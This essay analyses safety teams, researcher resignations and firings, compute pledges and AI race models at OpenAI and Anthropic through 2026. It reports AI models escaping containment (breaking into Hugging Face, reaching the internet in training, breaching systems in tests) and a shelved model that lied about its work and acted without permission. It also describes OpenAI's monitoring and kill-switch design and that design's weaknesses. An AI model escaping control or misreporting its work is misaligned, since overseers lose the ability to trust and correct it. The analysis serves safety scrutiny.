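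Senior executives also signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta had hired from OpenAI during the pay war. Both OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This makes the petition weak evidence that staff have power over their employers. Executives could support it because its requests were directed only at the government. They may even have wanted the same thing, since a lab that slows down alone loses ground to rivals, and a rule that binds every lab would prevent that.

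Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 withheld their names, so signing still seems to have felt risky to some people. By September the total had reached 1,386. Jasmine Wang, one of the OpenAI signatories, guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab employees. Some of those who hadn't signed will have disagreed, but others may never have considered signing or may have feared the consequences.

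### Resigning in public

Other researchers resigned, including Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, who quit on 9 February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he gave no specific reason but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He planned to study poetry after leaving.

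Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned that same week over advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label advertisements and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers. According to Tech Brew (2026), Hitzig expected OpenAI to break these promises because of the business it was building around advertising. Her objection was about the incentives a company faces once it depends on a source of revenue, and had little to do with catastrophes.

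Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention. Coxon, a 27-year-old capability researcher, had joined from OpenAI four months earlier. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned OpenAI equity, which his warning could make less valuable.

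Curi wrote that Coxon had attacked Anthropic's safety practices, but Coxon told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected that pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) summarises New York magazine's interviews with Coxon and seven other people who had left labs. By that account, he decided to leave after hearing Anthropic's research plans for the coming year, and some of the people he heard them from no longer expected governments to act in time.

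He also described colleagues who called themselves "ants" and would quickly switch to duller, lower-status work if the company's mission seemed to need it. A company can move staff like this between kinds of work without paying them more to accept a job they like less. It could fill safety posts this way, or capability posts if its leaders decide that the mission requires a stronger model.

Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Sharma's letter had drawn about 1 million. Jan Leike's complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", had drawn 6.1 million. Fortune judged that the argument had barely changed but the public had become more willing to hear it. If so, the pressure a resignation puts on a lab depends heavily on what else is in the news, which the person resigning can't control.

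Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also quotes him as saying that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Few companies in other industries would let a manager say this about their main product. Anthropic may tolerate it on principle, because Hubinger would be hard to replace, or for both reasons.

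### The price of speaking out

Until May 2024, OpenAI told some departing employees to sign a promise never to disparage the company or risk losing their vested equity. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* recounts that after Vox reported on the provision, Altman said it embarrassed him and that the company had removed it from its exit documents. Unvested shares only reward people for staying, whereas this rule put money they had already earned at risk. The more successful the company became, the more they stood to lose by criticizing it.

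Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the agreement even though the equity he stood to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and in the end he kept it. He and 12 other current and former lab employees then published a letter asking AI companies to stop using such agreements and not to retaliate against people who raise concerns. OpenAI's retreat shows that public exposure can change a company's rule quickly, but not how many people had already signed and kept quiet.

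The limits of dissent became an issue again on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had fired Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni for mishandling sensitive information. All three worked on safety or alignment and had publicly criticised the direction of the industry. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Three weeks before the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, he had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

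OpenAI suspected three employees of telling an outside safety researcher about its model designs. According to Hindustan Times, its security team asked them in September to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with the researcher. A week later, the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. In a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI cites a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything the three had described and denies ever firing anyone for raising concerns. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that he had communicated with METR in the wrong way, which he found strange because talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warning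 that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni denies sharing any intellectual property. The three also say they kept board members and top executives informed of their outside contacts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation, so outsiders can't settle the matter. The three criticised OpenAI for weeks without losing their jobs, which fits its claim that it did not fire them for speaking out, but their central role in the METR investigation gives some reason for doubt. OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in protecting designs that rivals would pay a great deal for, and companies do fire people for leaks. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two others over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires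 Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had modelled the effect of economic growth on existential risk.

The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. A researcher who can't tell which conversations with outsiders led to the dismissals will probably talk to outsiders less. The three dismissed researchers wrote that former colleagues had already become afraid to speak. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations on outside assessors and on keeping models easy to monitor. It later announced that it had run a pilot in which staff from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, assessed its safety systems. The company therefore adopted much of what the three had argued for, but a safety researcher deciding whether to make a similar case will also notice that they no longer work there.

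David Robinson's resignation suggests another limit. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier releases and helped draft the company's rules for deciding whether a model is too risky to release. Few employees were better placed to change things. Yet he concluded in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October that the company's culture was broken, because it released models, then found and fixed the problems. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports his view that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

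### Whether leaving helps

One argument for resigning is that it discourages labs from neglecting safety, because a lab that loses a scarce researcher has to find another and may also suffer bad publicity and attention from lawmakers. The opposing argument is that resignations remove the people most likely to object and leave decisions to those least concerned about safety. Both can be true of the same departure, so it helps to know who left, where they went and who replaced them.

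| Person | Job they left | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | Alignment lead, OpenAI (2024) | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab |
| Jan Leike | Co-head of long-term alignment research, OpenAI (2024) | Anthropic |
| Lilian Weng | Safety lead, OpenAI (2024) | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, OpenAI (2024) | Founded a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress |
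| Miles Brundage | Senior policy adviser, OpenAI (2024) | Founded AVERI, an independent auditor |
| Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic (2026) | Planned to study poetry |
| Jacob Coxon | Capability researcher, Anthropic (2026) | Left the industry |

These famous cases may not be typical, but three of the six people who worked on safety or policy went to other AI companies. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* notes that an earlier group of departing OpenAI safety staff had founded Anthropic. Such moves give a lab a strong commercial reason to look after its safety researchers, because it loses them to a competitor if it neglects them. But this incentive lasts only while some rival treats safety better. Coxon had already moved from OpenAI to the lab with the more cautious reputation, and when he lost confidence in that lab too, no competitor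 gained from it.

If ten of the 100 researchers in the example leave the industry altogether, pay rises to about $3.3 million and the split falls from 70, 10 and 20 to roughly 67, 7 and 17. Capability research loses 5 per cent of its people and safety research loses a third. This happens even if all ten had worked on capability, because safety researchers move over to replace them. If safety researchers couldn't do capability work, the departure of ten capability researchers would leave the safety teams the same size.

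The departures could still do good if they made safety work worth more to the labs. In the example, each safety researcher would have to become worth $0.5 million more for the safety teams to return to ten people. A quiet resignation almost certainly won't achieve this, but one that 100 million people read about might if it frightens customers or leads to a new law.

The losses are worse when those who leave would have accepted lower pay for safety work. In the version of the example with ten such people, they stayed in safety even when lobbying became much more profitable. If those ten have already left, the same rise in profitability leaves no one on the safety teams.

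Some evidence suggests that public pressure works. Four days after Coxon resigned, Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But OpenAI also had to answer for the Hugging Face attack, so Coxon's resignation was not the only pressure on the company and may not have influenced the promise at all.

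The evidence on whether objecting from inside works is also mixed. Kokotajlo told New York magazine that OpenAI's leaders were very good at listening to everyone, agreeing and then doing nothing. He had told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of highly capable AI were increasingly marginalised at the company. Kokotajlo had given up on OpenAI by then, so he is hardly neutral, but Robinson reached a similar conclusion after staying two years longer. However, the METR investigation relied on people such as Korbak, who knew OpenAI's systems and could explain them to outsiders, which someone who has resigned can't do.

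Many critics stayed at the labs. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relays that some insiders thought the problem fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Some feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back releases even when this was costly, and OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements.

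Hubinger and other colleagues had supported Coxon under their own names in September, but IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Axios did not name the employees who feared for safety in November. The October dismissals may have made people more careful. The employees were also discussing unreleased models this time, which could have got them fired at any lab.

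## OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, head of alignment, led the team and gave themselves four years. They hoped to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast computing power to have it do the remaining work. They also used the announcement to recruit people who had succeeded elsewhere in machine learning, telling them that now was the time to switch to alignment. Because these recruits would be leaving a field with plenty of chips, OpenAI promised the team a large allocation of its own.

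### The 20 per cent pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) words its promise of compute in two ways. The first dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". The second adds "over the next four years" and assigns the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, which OpenAI expected many teams to work on, so chips used by teams other than Superalignment could count toward the 20%.

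Both versions of the pledge cover only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and neither gives a yearly amount. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said nobody ever told the team how to interpret the pledge. It could mean 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

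The two readings give alignment very different shares of OpenAI's computing power. Suppose the company had 100 units in 2023 and doubled that every year. At 20 units a year, alignment would get 20 per cent of the total in the first year and 2.5 per cent in the fourth. At 5 units a year, its share would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

Half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never got close to the promised 20 per cent. It drew on the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more compute between reviews, but executives routinely turned the team down. These sources were all anonymous, though Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. On the most lenient reading, the company had until 2027 to deliver, so giving the team little compute in the first year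 didn't strictly break the promise.

Five of the sources said the shortage of chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. According to the sources, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to get chips from the leadership, and he did not return to work after the revolt. The team's supply of chips seems to have depended more on his influence than on the pledge.

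Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs in the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would emphasize testing models under development much more than theorizing about how to make later, more powerful models safe. Such testing is still safety work, but it also helps the company release its next product.

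In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April, told Fortune that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks, remained. He described the departures as people individually giving up. His count doesn't include staff who worked on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT, so it can't show whether OpenAI's safety staff as a whole shrank.

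### Compute credits and "code red"

In February 2026 OpenAI closed another team, Mission Alignment, and made its leader chief futurist. Gizmodo wrote that the team was apparently the successor to Superalignment. If so, OpenAI had closed two teams with the same purpose in less than two years. The similar names don't show, however, that Mission Alignment had inherited Superalignment's research or its claim to compute.

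That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was moving resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. The report, which appeared in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, relied on ten current and former employees. OpenAI's researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that executives often refused researchers who worked on anything other than language models, or gave them too few credits to test their ideas.

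Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this, saying that long-term, foundational research still took up most of OpenAI's compute and investment. He and the employees could both be right, because much long-term research is about language models, and a scientist with an idea outside that area would get no credits from it.

The people who felt neglected worked mainly on capability. They included the makers of OpenAI's video and image generators, and a vice-president who wanted to study models that keep learning after training. The person whose work was closest to safety was a policy researcher whose mission was to protect the mental health of users attached to ChatGPT, which two people called "impossible". The report is therefore fairly good evidence that competition narrowed OpenAI's research, but much weaker evidence that competition took chips from safety teams.

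Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent tests. A former employee told the Financial Times that Google and Anthropic now had stronger models, which left OpenAI less room to slow down.

### Safety moves into research

Wired reported on 10 July 2026 that OpenAI had merged its safety and research organisations. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her, because the previous head was leaving. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

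Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models at "a much faster cadence" and releasing them after shorter cycles, which made safety harder to coordinate. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) also quotes him telling Wired that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

There is a good case for having safety staff work with the people who train a model. They can then change what the model is rewarded for, as alignment researchers did with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Safety staff who first see a model when it is nearly finished can approve it, patch it or delay it, but by then the company has already used the compute and planned the launch.

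aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, points out that Glaese reports to Chen, who runs research. When a safety team wants to delay a model, its objection now goes first to managers who are also responsible for producing that model. They may still agree to the delay. But the chief executive might never hear about a disagreement that they settle the other way.

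An independent reporting line to the chief executive would help with that problem, though perhaps less than its defenders hope, because the chief executive faces the same rivals as the head of research. Superalignment had a company co-founder in charge who sat on the board when the team started, and it was still short of chips. OpenAI also has some review outside the research hierarchy. It wrote in a November 2026 post that its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether protections are sufficient, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The word "may" leaves unclear how often either body decides anything.

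A second dispute concerned the preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for these assessments. A model with "High" capability, such as one that makes existing routes to severe harm easier, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development.

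The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after two of the company's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described a spate of departures from its safety and alignment teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all of whom reported to Jain.

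The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, notes that neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether people who divide the work this way, under one manager, are still a team. It would be more useful to know whether they had as much time and compute for the work as before, which the denial doesn't cover.

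### How a race can lower safety

The disputes over OpenAI's teams concern how one company organises itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety even when every company is well organised and wants to avoid disaster.

In their model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

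Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and finds losing as bad as a disaster if e is 1. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Start with teams that don't know how capable anyone is, themselves included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the team gains ε × s × e / μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

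s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

With μ and e both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when there are two teams and 0.2 when there are five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. A team with four rivals will probably lose, so it has less reason to make a win safe.

When teams can see one another's capabilities, a smaller lead pushes the leading team to choose less safety. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team must set its safety at least Δ lower, so its AI would work with probability s − Δ at best. If it stays behind, its expected payoff from the leader's success is s × (1 − e). Overtaking is the better choice only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake. If e is 1, shrinking the lead from 0.5 to 0.1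 lowers that limit from 0.5 to 0.1, and the leader's safety falls with it.

More rivals don't always make things worse. The table gives the chance of disaster when e is 0.5, worked out from the paper's formulas.

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
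| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

The exception is in the middle row. When skill matters a lot and each team knows its own ability but not the others', only the weak teams gamble. A weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams. The bottom row is probably closest to today's labs, which can test one another's released models but can still hide their unreleased ones.

Economists have reached different conclusions about the number of rivals too. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) models players whose unsafe activity threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. In this model, the danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. But a later paper co-written by Polborn found the opposite in a model closer to how labs work.

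*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models each lab as dividing limited chips and staff between speed and safety. In the model, resources used for speed improve a lab's chance of reaching AGI first, while those used for safety lower the risk of doom but slow the lab down. If the same total is split among more labs, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises.

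If there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each would expect achieving AGI to leave it worse off. A firm that drops out would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. With fewer firms than that, giving each one more resources can make AGI arrive sooner and be safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Proposals to limit chips could therefore backfire in a market with only a few labs.

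Behavioural evidence also gives the theory some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. A taste for risk alone didn't explain the unsafe choices. Players also responded to their opponent, their own early choices and the fear of falling behind. The game can't show how a company with a safety staff and a board would behave, but it suggests that cautious people can end up taking risks.

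OpenAI's history up to early 2026 fits these models only loosely. Its rivals caught up and it concentrated on its main product, but executives were refusing chips to Superalignment long before the "code red". The fight over Altman's job explains the worst of that shortage at least as well as competition does.

### Pauses, monitoring and a shelved model

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI's rivals were at least as close as before, so the race models would predict no more safety than earlier in the year, and perhaps less. Instead, OpenAI repeatedly stopped work that would have made its models stronger.

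| 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|---|
| July | Two models broke into Hugging Face | Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| August | Tests suggested that a coming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run |
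| 20 September | A model in training got online through a network misconfiguration | Training of its most capable models until 1 October |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests | The model's release |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". Much of the cost came from moving experiments into more secure environments. Many Astra experiments had to wait for this move, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. At least for a while, a safety researcher could run an Astra experiment while a capability researcher waited. Two years earlier, the Superalignment team had been asking for spare chips and being turned down.

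OpenAI also built a new monitoring system. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, that it processes. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within another 30, they are supposed to pause the run. Fortune (2026) noted one weakness in the system, that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in that reasoning.

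The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it covers (running a model, as opposed to updating it). The 2023 pledge had the same figure but was a much larger commitment. If the monitored work took up 30 of a lab's 100 units of compute, the monitoring would use 6. The monitoring also supervises current models, whereas the pledge was for research on controlling future ones. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*).

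After the September escape, OpenAI had teams of its best hacking models search its own research environment for flaws. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models found flaws in almost every service that gave models limited access to the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its frontier models on saved copies of web pages. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a system OpenAI has also built, which can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

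Jain told The Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra, the shelved model, was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wrote that OpenAI deserved credit for cancelling the release and being open about it.

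Altman described the decision as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. His explanation is plausible, because few companies would pay for an agent that lies about its work. A manager with no interest in catastrophic risk might have made the same choice. OpenAI also had fairly little to lose by waiting, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to reuse the same base model for later versions. The merged safety organisation did at least pass on bad news about a model that was nearly ready to sell, though critics of the merger had reason to doubt that it would. Nobody knows whether an independent organisation would have reported the problem sooner.

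### Whether incidents made safety work pay

In the 2013 race model, nothing goes wrong until somebody has won, and then it goes wrong for everyone. The failures of 2026 came earlier and cost OpenAI in particular. The formula can be adjusted for this. Suppose a team loses an amount L for each unit of safety it gives up, whether or not it wins, because accidents interrupt its own work. In the version where nobody knows anyone's capability, the balance becomes

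s = μ × (1/n + L) / e.

With two teams and μ and e both set to 1, an L of 0.1 raises safety from 0.5 to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster from 50 to 40 per cent. The L term doesn't depend on the number of rivals. More competitors make each team care less about what happens if it wins, but a team whose own training stops loses that time however many rivals it has.

In 2026, a network misconfiguration lost OpenAI 11 days of frontier training. An engineer who had found it before 20 September would have prevented that loss, so it seems very likely that the year's incidents made such engineers more valuable to OpenAI. The company then put money and chips into this work. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces an OpenAI statement that it has reserved substantial compute for continuous attacks on its own defences.

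People who contain and monitor models gained first. OpenAI needed them to restart training, so their work also served capability. The incidents less clearly helped researchers who work on questions like Superalignment's, about controlling systems smarter than any that exist. OpenAI did say in August that it was increasing the compute for understanding how its systems reason and act, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but the company gave no amount.

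Better safety methods can also encourage a lab to go faster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) simulates three labs that start with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. When safety research becomes more productive, the labs put more compute into capability, which cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the reduction in risk. OpenAI's secure training environment could have a similar effect if it makes executives comfortable with larger runs.

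In the same simulation, a lab does little to reduce the risk by slowing down alone. If one lab cuts its capability research almost to nothing, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute. The risk falls to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if a common rule holds all three to the same low level. These figures also depend on Gan's assumptions, but the pattern resembles what happened in August, when OpenAI paused and Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down.

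Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about restraint by one firm. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they say that if a company can convincingly commit to more caution, its rivals should slow down too. The events of the autumn don't show whether they are right. Anthropic began limiting internet access for its newest models two weeks before OpenAI announced its own ban in October, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). But OpenAI says it had already moved its frontier models offline by 20 September, so it's unclear which lab acted first. Anthropic had also found that its own models had breached real systems during tests, so both labs may have been reacting to similar accidents rather than to each other.

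Before the change, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler had doubted that cutting data centres off from the internet was worth the trouble for a company acting alone. He thought researchers would practically have to move to wherever the chips were, such as Iowa. OpenAI found a cheaper way with its saved web pages, but other precautions will still cost more than one lab wants to spend. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reported that in September the company called for international standards to help solve "collective action problems". A lab that has already paid for monitoring and secure training has an additional reason to want such standards, because they would make its competitors pay too.

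Whether the higher return lasts may depend on the rules OpenAI has set for itself. If no more models escape, executives will find it easier to argue that 20 per cent is too much to devote to monitoring them. The safety cases introduced in 2026 offer some protection, because OpenAI now uses intensive attacks on its own defences to decide whether frontier training can go ahead. Capability teams therefore need the results of those attacks, whereas they never needed Superalignment's research. But OpenAI can still rewrite the requirement, just as it could decide what 20 per cent meant.

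## Anthropic's accounts and the share of resources that goes to safety

Outsiders could not tell from OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent how much computing power its safety researchers actually received. Anthropic has reported that safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026.

Anthropic released this figure in September, days after its chief executive called for the industry to slow down, and expected it to change if labs coordinated a slowdown. The company had a practical reason to measure chips, since it described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

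### How Anthropic arrived at 6 per cent

Anthropic used a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to label its computing use. The safety category included alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Work that served safety and capability equally counted as capability, so Anthropic calls the result conservative.

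A lab that wanted to look careful would count work that serves safety and capability equally as safety work. If another 10 per cent of Anthropic's research compute served both aims equally, counting all of it as safety would raise safety's share from 6 to 16 per cent, and splitting it evenly would raise the share to 11 per cent, with no change in how the compute was used. Anthropic's rule would keep the share at 6 per cent. The rule leaves little to gain from relabelling a training project as safety work, provided the classifier can tell which work serves both aims.

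Anthropic also published a figure of 12 per cent, which is safety's share of the computing power used for AI-led research. Soni, reporting for Reuters, applied the figure to research carried out by AI itself, as did Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and a detailed Korean summary of Anthropic's post by 박정환 (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*. Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, instead wrote that between 6 and 12 per cent of the company's computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. In the post, Anthropic treats the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute as separate measurements, so neither of Ghaffary's figures measures monitoring. They are also not shares of all the company's computing resources.

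The two figures also give a rough estimate of safety's share of the rest of Anthropic's research compute. If AI-led work used a quarter of the total, that share was 4 per cent. AI-led work can't have used much more than half, because its safety projects alone would then have exceeded 6 per cent of the total. Large training runs may explain why safety's share is lower outside AI-led work, since they use many chips and mostly count as capability work. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model.

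A week is a short sample for the same reason. If a big training run ends on a Monday, safety's share of resources goes up on Tuesday even though every researcher is doing the same job.

According to 박정환, outsiders would need the category definitions, published with the result, and a rerun of the classifier on a random sample to check the number. A rerun would expose a false total, but it would miss the error if the classifier mislabels the same kind of work every time, so somebody should also label part of the sample by hand.

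Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor figures like this one, but the public may still see little of what they find. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. An audited figure for the share of resources that goes to safety might be reported in roughly the same way.

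### What the share prospectus adds

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic filed the prospectus that American law requires for its planned sale of shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, at most 27 per cent of it on serving paying customers. At least 66 per cent, or $5.93 billion, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A year earlier, that share was just over half.

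The prospectus doesn't state what Anthropic spends on safety. If the July week was typical and the whole $5.93 billion paid for research, about $360 million of computing went to safety in six months, or 4 per cent of the company's total spending. This is only a rough estimate, because some of the $5.93 billion paid for the use of Claude in departments such as sales.

Safety research competes with model development for money, researchers and chips, and with customers for chips. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared resource and reports that customers want more than it can supply. Each dollar it spent serving them in the first half of 2026 brought in nearly $7 of revenue. The next dollar would probably have brought in less, but a manager who gave a safety team an extra $1 million of computing could easily have given up several million dollars in sales.

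Anthropic also has strong reasons to use the same chips for model development. In the blogger thezvi's reading, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He also thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company writes a prospectus to attract investors, who may not welcome heavy spending on research that earns nothing, so the lack of a safety figure is only weak evidence that the true figure is small.

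### From a question about people to one about chips

In April 2026, the monthly value of Claude's work inside Anthropic exceeded what the company paid its staff for the first time, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, which cites an amended version of the prospectus. The comparison somewhat favors Claude, because Anthropic valued the work at customer prices, which are several times the cost of running the model, and left out the stock that makes up much of a researcher's pay. But internal use grew more than 250-fold between January and September, so the value of Claude's work might have exceeded staff pay by the autumn even under a much stricter comparison.

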